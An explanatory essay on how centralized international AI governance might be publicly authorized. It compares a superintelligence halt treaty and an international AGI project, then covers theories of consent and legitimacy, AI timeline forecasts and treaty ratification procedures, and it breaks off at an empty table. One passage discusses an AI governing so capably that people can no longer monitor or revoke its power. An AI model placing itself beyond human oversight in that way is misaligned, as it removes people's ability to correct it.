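# How Centralized AI Governance Could Be Publicly Authorized: Treaties, UN Votes, Referenda, Citizens' Assemblies and Polls

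## What would be authorized, and what authorization means

Centralized AI governance means that one body or coalition decides whether and how anyone may build the most advanced AI. No such arrangement exists yet, and a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, make those decisions themselves. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, and then superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, politicians and public figures believe this competition could end in catastrophe, and they want governments to jointly control it or stop it.

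A body strong enough to do either would hold power over billions of people who never agreed to it. Governments could seek their agreement through treaties, UN votes, referendums, assemblies of citizens drawn by lot, or surveys of a sample of the public. Proposals differ greatly in what people would be agreeing to. A treaty that halts the work, a project run by a coalition of allies, and a project under the UN cover most of the range.

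### Three proposals

The halt treaty is the most restrictive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement would mainly limit training, the stage at which developers run large numbers of chips to produce a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. By the estimates the paper uses, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep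 more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips inside them.

Limits on chips alone would not hold, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. Member states would check compliance partly by interviewing the researchers, who are estimated to number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would govern the system. Other states could join the council, but the proposal aims to limit how many parties must agree to a change. The ban would in effect also apply to countries that refused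 to join the treaty. They would face export controls, then sanctions, and if one of them tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could act to disrupt the attempt.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead proposes building AGI, and eventually superintelligence, in one place. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that several governments would sponsor and oversee, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found it: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Non-members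 that also stopped would be "in good standing" and would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut everyone else out of trade in AI.

Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), votes are allocated by equity. The US holds 52 percent, the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them, countries in good standing share 10 percent, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could pass or block them alone. Forethought intends this. It describes its core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day, which makes the plan easier to sell in Washington and less prone to bureaucracy.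 One or more AI companies would develop the AI under contract. The shared decisions cover which company gets that contract, what constraints apply to the AI's values and loyalties, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who counts as in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and amendments to the treaty.

Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions, and the other founders' say even on those decisions depends on which one applies. In the main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine founders could stop it. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the other eight founders, with their 15 percent, could not block anything by themselves. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If votes count only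 on the equity that countries hold, then before any country buys from the 23 percent, the US would have 52 of 77 voting points. That is 67.5 percent, just enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Forethought surely does not want that outcome, since it lists constraining US power among the plan's purposes, but the wording of the voting rule could decide how much power the US has before anyone ratifies the treaty.

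The plan's author presents it as tentative. In footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, the author concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people and reports having become more hesitant about an international project since first writing. In the main text, the author more bluntly calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Fewer than one in ten people live in the nine countries.

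A single project under the UN would answer that complaint. Forethought describes one only in comparison with its own plan, as more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible. It also expects that a UN project would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In its simplest form, the project would be one AGI effort open to every member state and run by a board answerable to UN organs, with frontier development banned elsewhere. The UN has not come close to this. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a world with no agreed framework specifically for AGI, unlike nuclear energy or civil aviation. So far the UN has only advice, from an expert panel on AGI that the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly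 asked Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research network, to form and chair. More than 30 political leaders have backed something smaller than a project, a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

### Why one body, and why consent becomes a problem

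The argument for centralization is mostly about racing. A company or country that slows down to make its systems safe loses ground to those that do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore insist on covering every country. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Forethought wants a monopoly because a developer with no close rival could slow down at dangerous moments, and it thinks even pauses of a few months might be very valuable. Sharing control among governments would also make it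 harder for any one of them to use superintelligence to establish a dictatorship.

Some people who fear the AI race do not want one body in charge. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks instead for legislation that would put independent evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both proposals would need to pass the US Congress, whose authority over Americans has a settled basis in elections. They would reach other countries only as far as US law and US companies do.

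The halt treaty and the two projects have no such basis. Under the halt treaty, two governments could restrict what a computer scientist in Nairobi may study. The stakes could be larger under a building project. Forethought's researchers argue that if AI starts to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. People outside the founding countries would then live under a body they did not choose and cannot vote out.

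In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty includes powers open to abuse, such as monitoring data centres and tracking researchers, but they expect that without it perhaps one to ten individuals would control superintelligence. If they are right, the treaty would concentrate power less than the alternative, which is a reason to prefer it. But that alone does not give two governments the right to impose it on the others, and people who accept the comparison may still want to be consulted.

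### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories including Prince Harry, the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates, in addition to the three people in its title. The institute released a poll of American adults with the statement, and in its press release complained that companies pursue the technology without "broad public consent".

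The statement gives no way to measure buy-in. It leaves open which public counts, whether the majority must be in each country or across humanity, who would put the question, and who would declare the condition met. A government could commission a favourable survey to justify lifting the ban, or insist on a global referendum that nobody can organize in order to keep it.

The signatories also require public agreement for lifting the prohibition but don't mention agreement to the prohibition itself, though a worldwide ban needs inspectors, someone to command them, and penalties. A ban would hold back a technology that might cure diseases, and the halt treaty would take chips, jobs and research freedom from particular people. These effects weaken the argument that a ban needs no consent because it leaves people as they are. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a picture of what such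 a prohibition could look like in practice, but the conditions they suggest in their main text for lifting it don't include public agreement. They mention a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to take over development. World leaders may add further conditions.

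### Authorization, consultation and legitimacy

"Buy-in" can mean several things, and a project can have one without the others. If the nine founding governments signed Forethought's treaty and their parliaments approved it, those nine countries would have authorized the project. Authorization is an actual decision, by those entitled to make it, to give a body power within stated limits. If the project then invited people in Brazil to comment online on how the AI should behave, and published a summary of the replies, it would be consulting them. Consultation means asking for people's views without any duty to act on them. The Millennium Project already does something similar with Polis, a tool that lets large numbers of people agree or disagree with short statements about AGI governance and then maps where they disagree.

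Suppose a survey finds that seven in ten Brazilians trust the project and think it should be in charge. The project then has perceived legitimacy in Brazil, meaning that the people affected believe it has the right to rule. But Brazil has not authorized it, because nobody entitled to decide for Brazil has made that decision. Conversely, if Brazil's congress voted to join while most Brazilians thought the project was an American power grab, the project would have authorization there but very little perceived legitimacy.

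Legitimacy, used here without an adjective, means the right to rule, as judged by moral and political standards. Neither a vote in Brazil's congress nor a survey of Brazilians settles whether a body has that right. One person might hold that a body that prevents extinction has the right to rule whatever Brazilians think, while another might hold that no body has it without their vote. The distinction between legitimacy, authorization and public belief matters in practice because a ratified treaty gives authorization but may not win public support, while a survey measures what people believe but gives nobody any power.

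### Four questions for any mechanism

The people who can take part in an authorization, the people in whose name it is given and the people who will live under the body may be three different groups. In Forethought's plan, voters in nine countries would take part through their governments, but the plan would affect everyone.

The result of an authorization procedure may bind a state in international law, bind a government under its own constitution, or have no binding force. Some results require a government to follow a process, such as putting a question to parliament, but leave the outcome open.

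The time authorization takes runs from the decision to seek it until the result takes effect, including the drafting, the campaign, any domestic approval and the vote itself.

Public authorization requires that people can refuse, that their refusal changes something, and that they have a later opportunity to withdraw their consent. Forethought's draft partly meets these conditions by setting up an interim arrangement and requiring a definitive one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But the draft doesn't specify who would settle the definitive terms, and a country that refused to stop training frontier models during the interim would already have lost its trade in AI.

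The October 2025 statement can serve as a test case. Its signatories, 71,390 in one count on its website, were people who came across it and agreed, not a representative sample of any population. The statement binds nobody. It gathered support quickly, with over 50,000 names already on the list when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported the launch in its newsletter. It gave people no way to refuse, because a petition counts only its supporters. It plainly worked as publicity, but it authorized nothing, and its organizers did not claim that it did.

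### Three deadlines

Speed matters only against a date, and forecasters disagree about the date by years. They also date different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group shortened its estimates slightly and explained that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is a harder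 milestone, at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They changed their forecast because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the current pace of progress at Anthropic at roughly double the historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

OpenAI has a target near the same date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since it also serves to impress investors and recruits, but OpenAI can act on its target.

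These dates all fall before the end of 2028, and they give the shortest deadline, two years from now. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments have about a year, so even this deadline is lenient.

They may well be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. Another reason for caution is how quickly the forecasters change their estimates. In August, Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a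 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030, but by November he was among those expecting the harder milestone in 2027.

The middle deadline is five years, which runs to the end of 2031. It allows for Halstead's August estimate of a 40 percent chance that even the automated coder would come after January 2030, and for a deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and developers spent that time on alignment. He added that society needs more time for public deliberation. If an automated researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028, a delay of a year or two would move its arrival to between 2028 and 2030. Nobody has yet secured a delay of that size. According to Common Dreams, his November proposals include a wait of 60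 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

The long horizon is twenty years, to the end of 2046. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead still gave a 20 percent chance that the automated coder would not arrive by January 2035, and AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task would come even later. Forethought's draft treaty sets an outer limit of 2045 for a definitive arrangement. The twenty-year horizon would matter even if the short forecasts came true and governments responded by stopping, since Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt lasting decades.

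The deadlines therefore depend partly on which decisions need authorizing. A mechanism that takes five years could authorize a building project in time if the halt treaty took effect first and held. But the halt treaty also needs authorization, and on the shorter forecasts that would have to happen within a year or two.

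## Whose agreement is needed: the arguments from political theory

Under the halt treaty, a computer scientist in Nairobi could lose the freedom to study certain algorithms because of a decision made in Washington and Beijing. Political theorists disagree about whose agreement would give anyone the right to restrict her research. International lawyers have traditionally looked to her government's agreement. Others think she needs a say because the decision affects her, though Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, doubted that any international body could give her one. Still others think a body can earn the right to rule through its results and accountability, without a prior vote. These positions all concern agreement that people actually give or refuse, which is a separate matter from whether she would have agreed if asked.

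### The consent of states

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. On the traditional view, state agreement also makes an international body legitimate, giving it the right to rule if states created it by the recognized legal procedures. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call this the International Legal Pedigree View. This standard is easy to check, since a ratified treaty either exists or doesn't, and it lets a small country refuse a large one.

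On this view, the halt treaty would have authority in the US, in China and in every other country that ratified it, however its government came to power. If Kenya ratified, the treaty would bind the scientist in Nairobi. If Kenya refused, the coalition could probably still deny it chips, because states are mostly free to choose whom they trade with. But the coalition could not cite Kenya's consent to justify disrupting a project on Kenyan soil, and the treaty is meant to allow such disruption in any country that tries to build superintelligence.

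After ratification, states can also be bound by rules they did not specifically consent to. In *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, a study of environmental law, Bodansky (1999) distinguishes specific consent to a rule from general consent to a way of making rules. For example, a state can accept a court's jurisdiction over one dispute or over future disputes in general. Many environmental treaties rely on general consent. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the parties can adjust the controls on ozone-depleting substances if they include a majority of both developed and developing countries. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, the parties can vote to prohibit commercial trade in a species, and the ban applies to every member that does not opt out. The executive usually decides whether to opt out, so a new rule can take effect without a vote in the national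 legislature. For Bodansky, this illustrates the "insufficiency of state consent as a basis of legitimacy".

The halt treaty would probably run into the same problem. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall about tenfold every two years to keep the same models out of reach. The treaty's ban on algorithmic research is meant to prevent such improvement, but it would be hard to enforce perfectly. A parliament that approved the first limit would not have voted on the later ones. Its government could reply that parliament had accepted the procedure. That would be a good legal argument, since international law allows states to agree to be outvoted, but it is less persuasive morally when legislators cannot foresee what the procedure will produce. Yet if every state must approve every change, the most reluctant party sets the limit, a result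 the political scientist Arild Underdal called the "law of the least ambitious program".

Buchanan and Keohane raise the more basic objection that many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so their governments have no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. They also reject requiring every state's consent as a practical protection for weak countries, because it would give tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states form the majority in most multilateral institutions and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those institutions than inside them.

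Only part of that last argument applies to the halt treaty. Kenya might well be safer if American and Chinese AI projects were inspected. But the treaty's council would at first consist of the US and China, so Kenya would lack the strength in numbers that Buchanan and Keohane have in mind.

Few theorists now defend the pure version of state consent. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, calls the argument that consent justifies the authority of international law "long discredited", but thinks state consent may matter on other grounds. One possibility is equality between peoples. When democracies reasonably disagree about a rule, asking each to consent gives their citizens an equal voice. This reason applies only to governments that represent their citizens.

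### The consent of democracies

Buchanan and Keohane find consent much more plausible when it comes from democracies that respect rights. They propose a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless such states consent to it and continue to consent, perhaps by reaffirming the treaty at intervals. Not every democracy has to agree. Switzerland, for example, joined the UN only in 2002, and an institution that restrains unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging one objected. A supporter of the halt could extend this to a democracy racing to build superintelligence, arguing that it has no right to impose that risk on everyone else. That argument depends on how large the risk is, which the racing country would dispute.

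About 28 percent of the world's people could consent in this way, judging by the 2025 *Democracy Report* from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The report, which uses country experts' scores of political systems, estimated that the other 72 percent lived in autocracies in 2024. The share in democracies depends on where V-Dem draws the line. It classifies India, with almost 18 percent of humanity, as an electoral autocracy, and counting India as a democracy would raise the share to about 46 percent.

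Even then, if every state ratified a treaty, elected governments would have consented for less than half of the people it covered. By V-Dem's own count, the share would be little more than a quarter. Universal ratification would fully satisfy the traditional view, even though most people could not freely remove the government that signed for them.

China is the awkward case for the halt treaty. On Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, the Chinese government's signature could not transfer the consent of the Chinese people. It would still be worth seeking, because it would count as a promise to comply and the treaty would be nearly useless without it.

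Buchanan and Keohane also doubt that the consent of democracies would be enough. A weak democracy may join an international body because staying out would be ruinous, as Buchanan and Keohane think is true of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and such consent is hardly voluntary. Officials in any modern state make many decisions that voters never see, and an international body puts still more steps between voters and officials. Democracies also answer to their own citizens and tend to be richer than other states, so a body that answered only to democracies could work against the world's poorest people.

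Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as closer to work in progress than a finished publication, accepts that last drawback. It argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, the case for having a coalition of democracies run it is stronger than the case for a global democracy. Its most practical reason is that the US would have to give up a great deal of power under global democracy and might build AGI alone instead. Another reason is scale. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten more, in the note's loose orders of magnitude. The note also argues that most beings who matter morally would be left out either way, because they are future people, animals or digital minds.

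The arithmetic is a fair way to compare protection against dictatorship, and perhaps the range of values a project would take into account, but a poor way to judge whether anyone has been wronged. The nine founding countries would leave out more than seven billion people. An even worse plan from autocrats elsewhere does not weaken those people's claim to a say.

Forethought's most controversial argument is that including everyone might raise the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent approved of having a strong leader or the army run the country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a project. These attitudes to national government are some reason for concern. But almost a third of people in the likely member countries held them too, and democracies do not usually take the vote away from people with such views.

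### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle starts from individuals rather than states. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. Leaving Kenya out violates this principle. Ratification by the US Senate could be democratic for Americans and still give the scientist in Nairobi no say in a treaty that might end her career.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin worked out what the principle implies in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Who a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote, so the outcome cannot be used to choose the voters. The safe course is to include anyone whom any possible decision might affect. For most important subjects, that means nearly everyone in the world, and perhaps people not yet born.

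The idea that the whole world must be consulted is much less strange for superintelligence than for most subjects, where it looks like a reason to reject the principle. A town could hardly set its parking charges if it had to consult everyone in the world. But if the warnings about superintelligence are right, one project's mistake could kill everyone. A vote on the halt treaty would then belong to some eight billion people, or at least to the adults among them.

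If the all-affected principle requires a worldwide ban to have the agreement of everyone it affects, it requires the same of building the technology, and the companies now building it have not asked. Requiring a global vote only for the ban would favour the builders simply because they started first. This doesn't show that a ban has been authorized, though supporters of one sometimes treat it as settling the matter. Neither side has authorization, and the principle gives no rule for what to do in the meantime.

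Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, accepts that people have interests in what happens abroad but denies that global democracy follows from this. He argues that people in different countries do not yet depend on each other so much that treating one another justly requires a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. Because this is a claim about interdependence "at present", new facts could undermine it. If one laboratory could endanger every country, people would depend on each other that much in that area, though perhaps in few others. A reader who doubts the danger would not have this reason to reject his conclusion.

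Buchanan and Keohane object that global democracy isn't feasible. Besides voting, democracy needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials, and no worldwide versions of these exist. There is also no global public, in the sense of people who regularly argue with one another about shared problems within some agreed framework. A federation of existing states wouldn't solve this, since many of its members would be undemocratic.

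A single worldwide vote on one treaty might avoid some of these problems because it would not need a world parliament, but voters would still need honest information and the freedom to campaign, which most governments could deny them. Forethought raises a different problem with giving each person an ongoing vote. After AGI, a country might take control by quickly multiplying its population with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Forethought therefore prefers fixed voting weights for each country, though it admits that these could become badly disproportionate over time.

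### Dahl's scepticism

Dahl argued in his 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* that international organizations are not democratic and probably won't be. Even in democratic countries, he wrote, citizens have little control over foreign policy because the issues are remote and a small political elite handles them. An international body would be more remote still, and would have to combine publics that share neither a language nor much of a political life. A larger political unit can also deal with larger problems, but each citizen has less influence over what it does.

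He did not conclude that countries should avoid such bodies. He thought that calling them democratic would give them prestige they had not earned. Countries should instead describe them accurately, as systems in which officials bargain with one another, and weigh the loss of democratic control against the benefits.

The European Union is the obvious counterexample, and Dahl made an exception for it, writing in 1994 that elsewhere "no transnational structures exist with even the semblance of a democratic process" (quoted in Bodansky). The EU has an elected parliament, but in the mid-1990s that parliament had an equal say in only about a quarter of EU legislation. The political theorist David Held proposed a similar body for the world, a directly elected assembly of democratic peoples. The EU shows that neighbouring democracies can establish democratic control across borders after decades of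 integration, but it is weak evidence that the US, China and Kenya could do so within five years.

Another reply is that Dahl held international bodies to a standard that democratic states fail too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that democracies routinely hand power to unelected central banks, constitutional courts and regulators. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can monitor these institutions, judge their performance and take the power back. Dahl's defenders can accept this and still say that distance matters, because a parliament can rewrite the charter of its own central bank, but Kenya's parliament could not rewrite the mandate of a council run by two other governments.

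Dahl's position would require the governments behind the halt to tell their citizens plainly that it trades some democratic control over AI policy for safety. Legislators would then debate whether the trade was worthwhile. A narrow mandate and a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed, would limit the loss of control. That loss may also be smaller than it first appears, because a few companies make most of these decisions now. Citizens would mainly lose the option of controlling AI through their own legislatures, which few countries have used much and most could not use effectively against a foreign developer.

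### Results, expertise and accountability

Another argument justifies such a body by its usefulness. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. The scientist in Nairobi has good reason not to contribute to a catastrophe. If a competent technical body can tell which research is dangerous and she can't, its rules could have authority over her even though she never voted for them.

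David Estlund objects, in Rost's summary, that this confuses an expert with a boss, because knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. A doctor may know what you should eat without having any right to lock your kitchen. But a bad diet mostly harms the person eating it, whereas an unsafe AI project could harm everybody. Supporters of a halt need to argue from the protection of third parties, which is a stronger ground for coercion than expertise.

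Raz's test also requires a record by which people can judge the authority. Under a halt, the public could see whether inspectors found violations, stayed within their mandate and treated countries alike. But if no catastrophe occurred, they could not tell whether the treaty had prevented one or the danger had never existed.

Rost considers a harder case, in which an AI itself governs and understands people so much better than they understand it that they can no longer monitor it or revoke its power. A group of people who controlled a superintelligence might become almost as hard to remove. On this point the halt treaty is easier to justify than an AGI project, because its council would be strong, with inspectors and the backing of two military powers, but would not have a system that could outthink every government trying to leave.

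Buchanan and Keohane offer the most developed account of legitimacy without global democracy. They ask whether democracies continue to consent to an institution, and whether it avoids persistent violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. They also ask whether it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and whether its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. Their example of an institution that failed this last test is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government.

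An institution that fails one or two of these conditions might still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough, no better arrangement is available, and it is able and willing to correct itself. Supporters of a halt could make almost exactly this argument, but so could any government that wanted emergency powers, which is why it matters so much who checks the claim.

Buchanan and Keohane make openness to outside checks part of their standard for legitimacy. Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution works, but they can tell whether it hides things. They should distrust one that does, just as a buyer should distrust a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. So the institution has to explain its controversial decisions in public and release information that independent groups can interpret and legislatures can act on. It must also let outsiders challenge whom it answers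 to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and that more accountability of that kind would only entrench the problem.

For the halt treaty, this would mean publishing inspection results, giving reasons for each change to the training limits, and giving people in countries without a council seat a way to contest decisions. Treaty officials would want to keep some things secret, including any dangerous algorithms they found. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, but expect those who want secrecy to justify it. A council of two rival governments could easily avoid justifying its secrecy, since neither could make the other publish.

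### Who decides now

The companies building frontier AI mostly base their claim to authority on expertise and good conduct, and some publish the rules they follow. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) examines the 79-page "constitution" that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. He considers it serious and unusually open, but argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorization. Although the public can read the document, the company still decides what goes into it. He calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern how AI behaves.

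Consulting the public would not be enough to close that gap. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped by roughly half with the company's own constitution, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the exercise. Anthropic was free to leave it out, which makes the exercise consultation in the sense used here. Even if the results had been binding, only Americans would have had a say.

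In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri argues that good performance doesn't secure perceived legitimacy either. Social media gave far more people the means to publish and organize, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, could make those decisions fairer, but that wouldn't justify Meta's power to make them. This history supports Abiri's point that useful services can provoke a backlash. But billions of people kept using the platforms, so it is less clear that a body without authorization would lose the public's cooperation.

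Forethought concludes that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. Corporate governance was never designed for it, and an AGI built by a company would by default answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders. The comparison is persuasive for elected governments, but much weaker when a government acts on people abroad, who have no more say in that government than in a company.

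Elected governments sometimes want looser limits on AI than companies do. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting, but does not think the use of AI to choose bombing targets should depend on one chief executive's courage. He wants it decided through legislatures, treaties and the public.

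## Treaty ratification: what the historical record shows about speed

Governments usually give an international body power by treaty, and the proposed halt and Forethought's project both depend on one. Some treaties have taken effect within months of their drafting, while one has still not done so after thirty years. Much of the difference comes from which countries have to agree.

### From a mandate to a binding treaty

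The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control, recently went through all the usual steps. In December 2017 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to write it. Delegates first met in September 2018 and agreed on the wording in March 2023. Lawyers and translators then cleaned up the text, and the conference adopted it that June, which made the wording final but did not bind any country.

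The treaty opened for signature in September 2023. A state that signs a treaty of this kind promises only not to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to join. The US signed on the first day but has not ratified it.

To ratify a treaty, a government first gets whatever approval its constitution requires, usually from its parliament. It then commits itself to the other parties by depositing a formal document, which for the High Seas Treaty goes to the UN Secretary-General. The treaty's text sets how many deposits are needed to bring it into force. The High Seas Treaty needed sixty, followed by a wait of 120 days. The sixtieth arrived on 19 September 2025, and the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, binding only the states that had ratified it. Some treaties let governments apply the terms provisionally before entry into force.

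### Approval in the United States and China

The US president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present vote to approve ratification, and may still decide not to. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The senators from the 17 least populous states, which hold about 7 percent of Americans, would be enough.

The US Senate can act quickly on a treaty. It approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2 about a month after the Charter was signed. But nothing obliges the Senate to vote, and it took more than 36 years to approve the Genocide Convention after President Truman submitted it in 1949.

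One way for presidents to avoid the two-thirds rule is a congressional-executive agreement, which needs ordinary majorities in both houses. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of what a treaty would have needed. Congress has also used this method for arms control. It approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union, which capped launchers for long-range missiles, by joint resolution about four months after Nixon signed it.

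The other way is for the president to act alone, relying on constitutional powers or on authority from an earlier law or treaty. Barack Obama brought the US into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Donald Trump took the country out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump took it out again. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

A president probably could not adopt the halt treaty alone. It would make some training runs and some research illegal, and a president cannot create new crimes by signing an agreement. A 1961 law also bars the executive from limiting US armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authorization from Congress. A president might argue that a cap on commercial training runs doesn't limit armaments, but that would be hard to sustain once inspectors counted the Pentagon's chips. Even if two-thirds of the Senate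 approved the treaty, Congress would have to pass a law to implement it, because US courts don't enforce most treaty duties against private people without one. Since both houses would have to vote anyway, the congressional-executive route looks natural. It would also involve the House of Representatives, whose seats follow population much more closely than the Senate's.

China's constitution gives the power to decide on ratifying treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and decides by simple majority. The president then ratifies the treaty as the committee decided. A 1990 law lists the treaties that must go to the committee, including political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve lesser agreements. The halt treaty would surely go to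 the committee.

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and Xi Jinping handed the document to the UN Secretary-General the same day. Yet China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the day it opened for signature, in September 1996, and the committee has never voted to ratify it. The leadership in effect decides the timing, so ratification can take a day or be put off indefinitely. Either way, it is weak evidence of what people in China want.

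### Nine treaties

The table gives the dates of nine agreements. Talks rarely have a clear beginning, so the first column dates their start from a formal step, such as an opening conference, a mandate to negotiate or a first official draft. For the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, it instead uses President Eisenhower's speech proposing the agency.

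| Treaty | Talks began | Text settled | In force | Start to text | Text to force | Needed for entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
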